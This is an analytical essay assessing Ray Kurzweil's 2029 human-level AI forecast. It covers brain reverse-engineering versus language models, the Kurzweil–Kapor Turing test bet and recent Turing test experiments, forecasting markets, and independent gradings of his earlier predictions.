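Language models and the neocortex both consist of very many simple units in layers, and both store what they learn in the strengths of connections. Developers use much the same transformer design for text, images and sound, which gives some support to the idea behind Kurzweil's 2012 theory, that one general procedure can handle many kinds of input.

Language models differ greatly from the brain. Neurons in the neocortex send brief pulses, and signals flow constantly in both directions between its areas. In a transformer, numbers pass through the layers in one direction for each new token. Transformers also have no equivalent of Kurzweil's 100-neuron modules. A person keeps learning throughout life, while a language model's connections normally stay fixed after training. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of ten. Meta trained its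 Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much.

The phrase "re-creating the powers of the neocortex" is therefore reasonable if it refers only to what the networks can do, but misleading if readers take it to mean that engineers worked out how the neocortex does these things.

Recordings from human brains provide a more direct comparison. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues studied nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, processed the transcript. The researchers found signs that the patients' brains were predicting each word before they heard it. They also asked a separate group of people to guess each next word. The words this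 group found more predictable tended to be the ones GPT-2 rated more probable, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

A later study, *From Language to Cognition* (Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the resemblance has limits. It compared language models of eight sizes with recordings from people's language regions, at 34 points in training that covered 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain improved mainly as the models learned the rules of language. It was more weakly related to the models' world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. This comparison therefore offers Kurzweil the least support on the abilities that matter most for his claim about human-level AI.

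Even a close match would not show that the design came from the brain. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its designers had not used the recordings that researchers later compared it with. Systems that face the same problem can independently arrive at similar solutions, as octopuses and humans both evolved eyes with a lens. The similarity is even less surprising here because people wrote the text that the model learned to predict. The method of comparison also makes a match easier to find, because researchers usually fit a formula that converts the network's internal values into predicted brain activity. A good fit shows that the network contains relevant information, not that the brain processes it in the same way.

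Sejnowski also compares the way a transformer feeds each new word back into itself to a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help control sequences of movements. He suggests that the basal ganglia might do something like attention. Neuroscientists would need to test these ideas, which came from looking at the brain with the transformer already in mind. He adds that it would be surprising if brains did not learn by predicting one step at a time, since the method works so well in machines.

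Language models do depend on human brains in one sense, because they learn from text that records what people have thought. Training on that text captures some of the results of human intelligence without anyone examining a brain. Sejnowski proposes training a large network in the same way on recordings of brain activity and behaviour. He reports that Gerald Pao, a researcher in Okinawa, has used recordings of flies and larval zebrafish to build models that reproduce how the flies walk and how the fish try to escape from water low in oxygen. Sejnowski speculates that a network trained on one person's brain activity could become a lasting copy of that person. If that worked, better scanners would still be essential for collecting training data, but nobody would have to work out the brain's methods first.

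## Is the 2029 date holding?

Kurzweil's 2029 date looks safest under the version of the Turing test he bet money on. Language models have already passed several shorter versions. The date looks less secure under two broader standards he has used. In 2005 his standard was the full range of human abilities, and in 2024 it was the level of the best people in most fields.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

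Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The wager is on Long Bets, a register of public wagers run by the non-profit Long Now Foundation. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, sit on a committee of three and choose the third member together. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants, or foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by instant message, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils try to seem human, and both they and the computer may make up their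 life histories.

Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of the three it receives, equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

Suppose that judges A and B label the computer human and judge C labels it a machine. The computer has met the first condition, but it can still pass or fail on the ranks, as in these two invented trials:

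| Candidate | Trial 1: ranks from A, B, C | Median | Trial 2: ranks from A, B, C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 |

In trial 1 the computer beats two foils and passes. In trial 2 it fools judges A and B, who both take foil 3 for the machine, but they rank the computer only just above him. It beats only one foil and fails.

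The second condition is stricter. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils, it would have the same chances as a fourth person in its place. Suppose each judge picked one of the four at random as the machine. Each would then call the computer human three times in four, and it would meet the first condition about 84 percent of the time. The median ranks would also fall in random order, so it would meet the second condition more than half the time but far from always.

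Other rules help Kurzweil. Each session has at least three trials, with no set number that the computer must pass. A machine with an even chance of passing each of three independent trials would have an 87.5 percent chance of success if it needed one pass and a 50 percent chance if it needed two. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, although the foundation need not hold more than two of these. He wins the bet if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

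The choice of judges probably matters more than any of this. The committee could appoint people who have spent years studying language models, but not anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even an external computer. A judge therefore presumably could not run the replies through AI-detection software.

### What Kapor thought a machine would lack

Kapor gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). A judge may ask about anything in human experience, including art, science, personal history and the connections between them. Kapor thought that people's bodies, senses and feelings shape everything they think and say. A computer had none of these, so a smart judge could expose it by asking about things people know from experience.

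Kapor's best argument was about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, such as how to stay upright on a bicycle. He thought that people learn mainly from experience and that "book learning is a layer on top of that". Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading. But Kapor argued that if nobody had written down the most important knowledge, a machine could scan a whole library and still sound like a savant with obvious gaps.

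In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil replied that machines would have bodies too, real and virtual. He agreed that emotion was at least as basic as reasoning, and said understanding it would be the main target of brain reverse-engineering. On consciousness, he pointed out that the Turing test measures performance, so a machine only needs to behave as a self-aware person would to pass.

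Kurzweil called Kapor's point about experience the most compelling one Kapor made. He answered that machines would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact over the web. He also conceded that a machine would have to defend an invented life history, which is harder than defending a real one. He concluded that a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass for a human.

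Language models test this disagreement fairly directly because they learn mostly from text. People write a great deal about fear, grief and cold water, so some experience gets into the training data. Only a test can settle whether enough gets in for a model to withstand two hours of questions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers that favours Kapor. The model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about being afraid and about the discipline of training were unconvincing.

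### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment, run at the University of California San Diego. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, for five minutes in total, and then had to choose which one was the human.

The experiment ran once with 126 students and again with 158 paid participants recruited through Prolific. The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Judges who could not tell a program from a person would pick the program as the human half the time.

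Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent, ELIZA 23 percent and GPT-4o 21 percent. The students were slightly better than the online group at spotting the machines, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life.

The two successful models had a persona prompt with instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the researchers told the same models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Bergen as doubting that the models had "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". This suggests that GPT-4.5 could imitate a person convincingly but needed someone else to specify what kind of person to imitate.

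The role was also easy to play. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that in an earlier two-person version of the experiment, the prompt told GPT-4 to admit that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. They compare this to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose makers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its promoters announced in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it, though he could have claimed the announcement as support for his forecast.

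A score of 73 percent is odd because a perfect imitation should score 50. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that an experiment has gone wrong if judges recognise the real people less than half the time. At the least, these judges had a mistaken idea of how strangers chat online. Most of them made small talk, Dolan reports, and they tended to treat typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person, although a model can imitate all three.

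The earlier two-person experiment is a useful check because its judges had no second candidate for comparison. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that they took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time, but recognised actual people only 67 percent of the time. It stresses that the judges were strangers to the people they talked to, had only minutes, and were not recruited for their skill at catching machines. Judges who were familiar with language models or had played before did better, so Kapor's side of the committee will presumably want judges like them.

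### Does more time help the judges?

Five minutes shared between two candidates gives each about two and a half minutes. The bet allows two hours each, about 48 times as long.

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With a persona prompt, GPT-5 passed for the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent. ELIZA dropped to 17 percent.

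Temtsin and colleagues note that the machines won by a narrower margin than in the five-minute games, and ask whether an even longer game would reverse the result. But that comparison is between different models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. LLaMa, the only leading model tested at both lengths, scored 56 percent each time, so tripling the time did not help judges against it. Even in the longer games, judges had only seven or eight minutes per candidate, far less than two hours.

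Temtsin and colleagues ran their own experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, setting no time limit and following Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. Turing had compared the machine's success with a man's success at pretending to be a woman, so they ran 37 games of each kind. They kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the machine games because Turing wanted judges who were not experts. Both kinds of game took longer than five minutes, and only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human.

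This is the best result for Kapor so far, since ordinary people with enough time identified the machine almost every time. However, the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. Either the longer games or the weaker model may explain the difference from Jones and Bergen's findings, and the experiment cannot separate the two. In a smaller test that Temtsin and colleagues describe, the games lasted only seven minutes and the judges still identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten, which suggests that time was not the whole explanation.

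In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Finnish experiment with a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and the result favours Kurzweil. Judges sent written questions and got two answers to each, one from a person and one from the model. After every question, they guessed which was which and explained why. They had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

The researchers had preregistered their prediction that the model would fail. Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Most of the people who signed up also used language models themselves. But of the 36 judges who finished, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 could not decide.

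This time, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The model could therefore work out how to seem human, something Bergen had doubted the models he tested could do.

Thirty-six judges are too few to prove that nobody can tell the AI from the human. The researchers subtracted wrong answers from right ones and divided by the total, which gave a score of 0.03 with a margin of error of about 0.33. That is consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Judges also asked only about five questions on average, so the games were less searching than their length suggests. Two hours of instant messaging would allow many more questions, and a judge could interrupt,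 change the subject and come back to an earlier answer.

The judges' explanations are at least as interesting as the score, which runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right.

| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
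| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, mostly because they assumed that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. In one game, the judge picked as human the respondent who wrote the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" and left out a comma. Judges who tested for the known limits of language models did best, though with 24 rounds this could be luck. The two researchers disagreed at first on how to classify 39 percent of the rounds, so the categories are rough.

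Kapor's argument was about the physical world, but questions about it did not help the Finnish judges. Fourteen rounds are hardly enough to refute him, though, and the climbers' test supports his argument. The climbers knew exactly how fear on a rock face ought to sound, an advantage most judges lack. Kapor would have a better chance of winning if the committee chose judges and foils who shared an unusual physical experience.

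### Has anyone won?

The recent experiments differ from the bet in the length of the conversations, the number of candidates and the choice of judges.

| Test | Length | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet's rules | 2 hours with each candidate | 1 machine, 3 people | Undecided |
| Jones and Bergen, main experiment | 5 minutes, shared | 1 machine, 1 person | GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of games |
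| Jones and Bergen, repeat | 15 minutes, shared | 1 machine, 1 person | GPT-5 passed for the human in 59% of games |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | 1 machine, 1 person | One judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | 1 machine, 1 person | Judges did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2 |

Some researchers have moved further from the bet's format. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into chat rooms, four at a time, for three minutes. Nobody knew how many of the others were human, and both the people and the models had to guess which ones were. People still took some models for humans. A group chat is closer to the way many people talk online, but a machine can avoid detection in one by saying little, which it could not do in two hours alone with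 a judge.

None of these experiments settles the bet. Under the terms on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts. A machine might already be good enough to pass, but Kurzweil can't win until someone organises the interviews.

The bet's format may even be easier for a machine than the experiments were, because the judges could mistake any of three human foils for the machine. But the bet's judges also have much more time and may know far better what to ask. The evidence so far does not show which difference will matter more.

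### All the ways people are intelligent

Kurzweil's 2005 definition of human-level AI included musical ability, emotional understanding and physical skill, which a text chat barely tests.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test in which people heard spoken dialogues and judged whether a speaker was human. In English, the best system passed as human 37.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for real people. In Chinese, the figures were 36.6 and 70 percent. GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, scored 25.9 percent in English and 23 percent in Chinese. Longer dialogues made no significant difference.

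These results bear on one of the three gaps Kurzweil described in 2024, that language models miss things text conveys poorly, such as tone of voice. Even if a machine used all the right words, listeners could still recognize it by how it said them. The difference between 37.8 and 86.7 percent is large, but several of the systems were already old when the results came out, and developers have a strong commercial reason to make voices sound natural. This gap alone is unlikely to keep a machine from reaching human level by 2029.

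Physical skill is a more serious obstacle. The Total Turing Test requires a machine to act through a robot body as well as talk. From 1991 to 2019 the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, offered a gold medal and $100,000 for passing it, and no entrant won. In August 2026 Temtsin and colleagues knew of no technology that could pass the test.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed an easier test, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A mid-2025 copy of the question's page on Manifold, where people bet on future events with play money, showed a 39 percent chance of this happening before 2029. Robots have improved since, so that estimate may be too low now. But most adults can make coffee without thinking about it, and a robot that did so would have shown only one of hundreds of household skills.

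### As good as the best people

The 2024 book raises the standard from an average, educated person to the top experts. As Losey explains it, the machine has to match them in law, medicine, the liberal arts, science, engineering and mathematics, and especially in software and AI design, which no human has ever come close to doing. Losey thinks this strict standard is why Kurzweil stayed with 2029 when Elon Musk and others were predicting 2025 or 2026. He adds that Kurzweil now admits 2029 looks pessimistic.

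Kurzweil wrote "most" fields rather than all, and the difference could decide whether the forecast comes true. A machine that led in eighteen of twenty fields would satisfy his wording but not Losey's, and progress in the last few fields may well be the slowest.

Machines have already reached an elite level at some kinds of reasoning. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Models have kept improving since then, so the result is a lower bound on their current ability. But mathematics problems of this kind also suit them, because developers can train a model on problems whose answers they can check.

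Experts do a lot that no examination measures. A good scientist chooses a question worth asking, notices when a result is too good to be true, and keeps a project on course for months. A good doctor or lawyer also has to be reliable. If a machine gives an expert answer nine times out of ten and a confident wrong one the tenth time, its average score may look excellent, but someone still has to check everything it does. So a high score on hard questions is weaker evidence that a machine meets the 2024 standard than it seems.

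The persona prompts support Kurzweil's view that a machine would have to hide how clever it was to pass the Turing test, since the models won partly by making human mistakes. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

But the experiments contradict his claim that a machine that could pass for human would already outdo the best people in most fields. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in five-minute chats in 2025, when it was nowhere near the best experts in most fields. It only had to play an unremarkable young person, who would not be expected to diagnose a rare disease or find the flaw in a proof. Two hours with a determined judge would be harder, but the judge would still be looking for an ordinary person. A machine could therefore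 win Kurzweil's bet years before it met his definition of human-level AI. It could also meet the definition and still lose the bet because it was bad at pretending to be human.

Some researchers want evaluators to stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a person. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that makes this case and argues that the idea of human-like intelligence still has too much influence on how people judge progress towards general AI. Other measures may well be a better guide to which systems are useful, but they can't settle Kurzweil's forecast, because it is about matching people.

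### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of the bet differ widely. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that an AI will pass the bet's test before 2030 at 85 percent, on a question posted by Matthew_Barnett (2020). A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a page on Manifold, listed a market on almost the same question at 55 percent and another on the same test at 52 percent.

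The two sites use different methods and attract different people, and Manifold's related markets may have had few traders. Some of the gap may also come from doubts about whether anyone will hold the test in time and how strictly the judges will run it. All three figures predate the Finnish experiment, which should probably have raised them a little.

Metaculus (2022) has a separate question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, in which knowledgeable judges try hard to catch the machine. In October 2025 the central estimate was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. The site's forecasters therefore gave a little better than even odds that a machine would pass such a test by the end of 2029, much less than 85 percent. The bet's committee could easily choose judges who make its test just as hard.

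Metaculus also asked how long it would take to develop a general AI system after a machine passes a simpler, text-only Turing test. The central estimate from 41 forecasters was 1.33 years. The sample is small, and the answer depends on what counts as general AI, but these forecasters expected a gap between two events that Kurzweil treats as one. Adding 1.33 years to a pass in May 2029 would put general AI in September 2030, although the two questions refer to different tests.

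On another Metaculus question, 65 forecasters in October 2025 gave a 13 percent chance that, before 2030, an AI would follow an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to choose products, deal with suppliers and recover from its own mistakes for weeks. Most people would fail too, so the task is a poor test of average human ability, but a machine that matched the best people in business ought to have some chance.

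AI researchers have given later dates than Kurzweil's, though for a more demanding goal. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. The combined answer was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, which implies a chance somewhat above 10 percent by the end of 2029.

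The same researchers didn't expect machines to have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is a set of tasks. Answers that depend so much on wording can't be precise. They are also unstable, since the 50 percent date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. That shift suggests that these experts had been underestimating progress, and they gave their latest answers before most of the models in the recent Turing tests existed.

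### The odds under each definition

Kurzweil seems to have about a three in four chance of winning his bet, provided that someone runs the test. That estimate falls between the Manifold and Metaculus figures. The best reason for doubt is that no current model has faced two hours with judges chosen for their skill at telling AI from humans.

Whether AI will meet the 2024 standard is harder to predict. A machine that outperforms the best people in most fields of mental work by the end of 2029 is a realistic possibility, but betting on it would be much riskier than Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. If the standard means every field, the date looks unlikely to hold.

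The 2029 date also looks unlikely to hold under the 2005 definition, mainly because that definition requires physical skill. Within about three years, robots would have to match an ordinary person's competence in unfamiliar places. Bettors in mid-2025 put the chance of a robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen before 2029 below 50%.

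## What credit does a forecast earn if its date holds and its route fails?

If a machine reaches human level by the end of 2029 without help from brain scans, Kurzweil will deserve partial credit. He argued for decades that growth in computing would bring human-level AI by about then, and success would support that argument but not his account of where the software would come from. The distinction matters for his later forecasts, such as uploading and the Singularity in 2045, because readers need to know whether his method works or he made one good guess.

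### Full, little or partial credit

The case for full credit is that Kurzweil named an event and a year, and that few people polled at the 2006 Dartmouth conference expected human-level machines so soon. His bet with Kapor also doesn't depend on how engineers build the machine.

Kurzweil would claim credit even if the date slipped a little. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) described his film about the future, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor therefore wins their bet, but Kurzweil argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct" because his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries.

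He has a point, since 2033 is much closer to 2029 than to 2100. But if the date can slip by four years and the route can change completely, all that remains of the forecast is that machines will reach human level by some method in roughly the first third of the century. Moravec and Vinge predicted something similar in the 1990s without relying on brain research for the software.

The case for giving such a forecast little credit is that a forecaster's reasons show whether to trust him next time. Suppose a mechanic warns that a car will break down within a month because its brakes are worn, and three weeks later the engine fails. He was right about the timing, but the owner should get a second opinion on his next diagnosis. Brain research was as central to Kurzweil's forecast as the worn brakes were to the mechanic's. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil still expected researchers to simulate the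 whole human brain by around 2029.

Suppose the mechanic had also pointed out that the car was twenty years old. Age wears out engines as well as brakes, so he would deserve some credit. Growth in computing plays a similar role in Kurzweil's forecast. Researchers would have needed cheap computing to run models of the brain, and AI companies needed it to train language models. Prices fell more slowly than he predicted, but the companies spent much more to make up for it.

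Kurzweil's route failed in the sense that nobody has carried it out, because the scanners he expected never arrived. In a 2012 paper hosted by Open Philanthropy, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala treat plans as a separate type of prediction about AI. A plan, in their sense, is a prediction that a certain project will succeed if people carry it out, and one of their examples is scanning a human brain and simulating it. Kurzweil's route was partly a plan of this kind. Algorithms taken from the brain might still have produced human-level AI if researchers had been able to find them. But Kurzweil was wrong about how soon they could try, and a forecast with a date has to get that right.

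### An example with invented numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that in 2005 the brain route had a 50 percent chance of producing human-level AI by 2029, and an independent route that used no brain data had a 10 percent chance. The date fails only if both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the date has a 55 percent chance of holding.

Suppose it then becomes clear that the brain route will not succeed in time. Human-level AI by 2029 now has only a 10 percent chance. Anyone who believed the date because of brain scanning should have lost most of their confidence as the scanners fell behind, unless they had found another reason to believe it.

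Cheap computing could be that reason. Suppose it raises the chance of the independent route to 40 percent.

| Chance that the date holds | Independent route at 10% | Independent route at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows how brain research will go | 55% | 70% |
| After the brain route has failed | 10% | 40% |

The same numbers show what people could learn if AI succeeded without brain data. One view is that computing determines when human-level AI arrives, and another is that people must understand the brain first. Suppose that, once the brain route has failed, the chance of success by 2029 is 40 percent under the computing view and 2 percent under the brain-first view. Suppose also that brain research was equally likely to fail under both views, so its failure favours neither.

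Success would then be twenty times as likely on the computing view as on the brain-first view. After a success, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should be about 95 percent confident in the computing view, and someone who had given it a one in five chance should be 83 percent confident. If 2029 ended without success, the person who started at 50 percent should drop to about 38 percent. Success would change these estimates much more than failure because the brain-first view almost rules out success by that date.

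IBM's Deep Blue is a small precedent. It beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which Kurzweil notes was a year earlier than he had predicted in his first book. Deep Blue won mainly by fast search, and its designers did not need to know how a grandmaster's brain works. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the match is weak evidence about human intelligence in general.

Success without brain data would also support explanations the example leaves out, such as that the date depended on the supply of text or on inventions like the transformer. Language models needed training text and suitable methods as well as computing. The two routes may also be linked. If chips had stopped improving, progress on both would have suffered, and AI companies may have slowed brain research by attracting people who would otherwise have done it.

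Kurzweil never gave separate odds for reverse-engineering the brain and for methods not based on it, so nobody can calculate how much credit he is due. He deserves some credit because he allowed for the other methods, but he can't claim that his forecast relied mainly on them.

### Does convincing conversation require understanding?

Kurzweil's 2005 premise was that convincing conversation requires mastering the principles of human intelligence. Engineers built language models without mastering those principles, so if the models converse well enough to pass the Turing test, the premise looks false. Kurzweil can keep the premise only by holding that the models fool the judges with some kind of trick, which would not count as a real pass.

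If Kurzweil drops the premise, he loses his main reason for thinking that AI needed brain research. If he keeps it and dismisses the models' conversation, he loses the evidence he used in 2024 to defend the 2029 date.

The credit depends largely on how hard the test is. Kurzweil describes a 2008 contest in which a chatbot called Elbot convinced three of twelve judges that it was human. One more judge would have put it past the contest's 30 percent threshold. Elbot had obviously not mastered the principles of human intelligence, so the premise that a machine must master them to pass was never plausible for an easy test. That premise should be judged by a hard test, such as the two-hour interviews in the bet, which no language model has yet faced.

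Kurzweil could reply that training discovers the principles by itself. A network predicts the next line of a proof better if it can follow the logic, and the next line of a quarrel better if it can keep track of what each person wants. It might therefore end up with the methods people use, even though nobody found them by studying a brain and the network's builders don't understand them.

This may be partly true. Comparisons between language models and brain recordings have found some resemblance, mostly in how they handle the rules of language. But anyone who defends the premise this way has to give up the argument Kurzweil built on it, in which people first learn the principles from the brain. In his 2010 review he compared this to aviation, where engineers learned Bernoulli's principle and then used it to build aircraft. If training can find the principles by itself, progress in brain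 scanning can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

The reply could also make the premise impossible to refute. If the only evidence that a network has mastered the principles is that it converses well, any machine that converses well will confirm the premise, however it works. A fair test would need other evidence. For example, researchers could describe in advance how people keep track of what someone else knows, then look inside a network to see whether it uses the same method and makes the same mistakes. Until they have done this for a wide range of abilities, the reply is a reasonable guess.

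On present evidence, Kurzweil was probably wrong that people had to understand intelligence before they could build a machine that converses like a person. He may have been right that the machine itself has to acquire something like human methods, but that would not explain why he expected such a machine by 2029.

### Kurzweil's marks for himself

A forecaster's record can help show whether one correct date is typical of him. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is useful here because it lists many forecasts for 2009 and 2019 as well as the one for 2029.

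Kurzweil graded the 2009 list himself, rating 115 of the 147 predictions as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two, which he thought fair because the book's forecasts were by decade. He combined the first two groups to get a score of 86 percent.

Some of these were real successes. Laptops had overtaken desktop computers, for example, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had correctly predicted wide military use of drones. Others passed only because he read them generously:

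- He had predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, and his examples included phones in shirt pockets and a jacket with many pockets for gadgets.
- He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers.
- He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on or around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct, partly because newer chips had several processing cores and he counted each core as a computer.
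- He had predicted growing confidence that a machine would soon pass the Turing test. He marked this correct and cited the 2006 Dartmouth poll, but a poll taken once cannot show that confidence was growing.

Kurzweil also graded some of his predictions for 2010 from *The Singularity Is Near*. He rated as correct the prediction that tiny devices would "project auditory environments". As evidence he cited Lloyd Watts's noise-removing phone chip, and he disclosed that he sat on the company's scientific advisory board. But the chip removed traffic noise from calls, which is not the same as projecting an auditory environment. His other example was a loudspeaker that sends sound in a narrow beam, which he admitted was not yet in consumer products.

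In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie complained that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His example was a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true in 2005, when smartphones and tablet computers were on sale.

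Rennie also reported that in January 2010 Kurzweil told a blogger that 102 of the 108 predictions his 1999 book made for 2009, or 94 percent, were correct or essentially correct. By October, he counted 147 predictions and gave himself a score of 86 percent. The book's text had not changed, so the difference came from how he divided it into predictions and judged them.

Kurzweil fairly complained that his critics tended to pick out a few failures and ignore the rest of his predictions. One critic had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. The best response is for other people to grade all of his predictions.

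### What other people's marks show

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people responded, and one of them rated every statement. A second group took part through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good works.

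The nine volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true, while the Youtopia group gave only 30 percent those ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. He pointed out that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions that a person could get half right by tossing a coin.

He repeated the exercise in 2020 in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, offering volunteers 105 statements in random order and the same five-point scale. The results were much worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent false. Many of the failed forecasts were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not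 tell who was really in the room.

| Who marked the forecasts | Number and target year | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
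| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out several problems with the volunteers' scores. Some volunteers may not have known that a technology existed. Many predictions also depend on one another, so a single mistake about chips can produce several wrong answers. Dividing the text into statements can also raise Kurzweil's score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave him a point for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

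The programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86 percent score, and judged only 7 percent of them accurate. Luu blamed Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth everywhere and overstating the evidence to fit. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year annually within a decade. Luu put the actual annual gain at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

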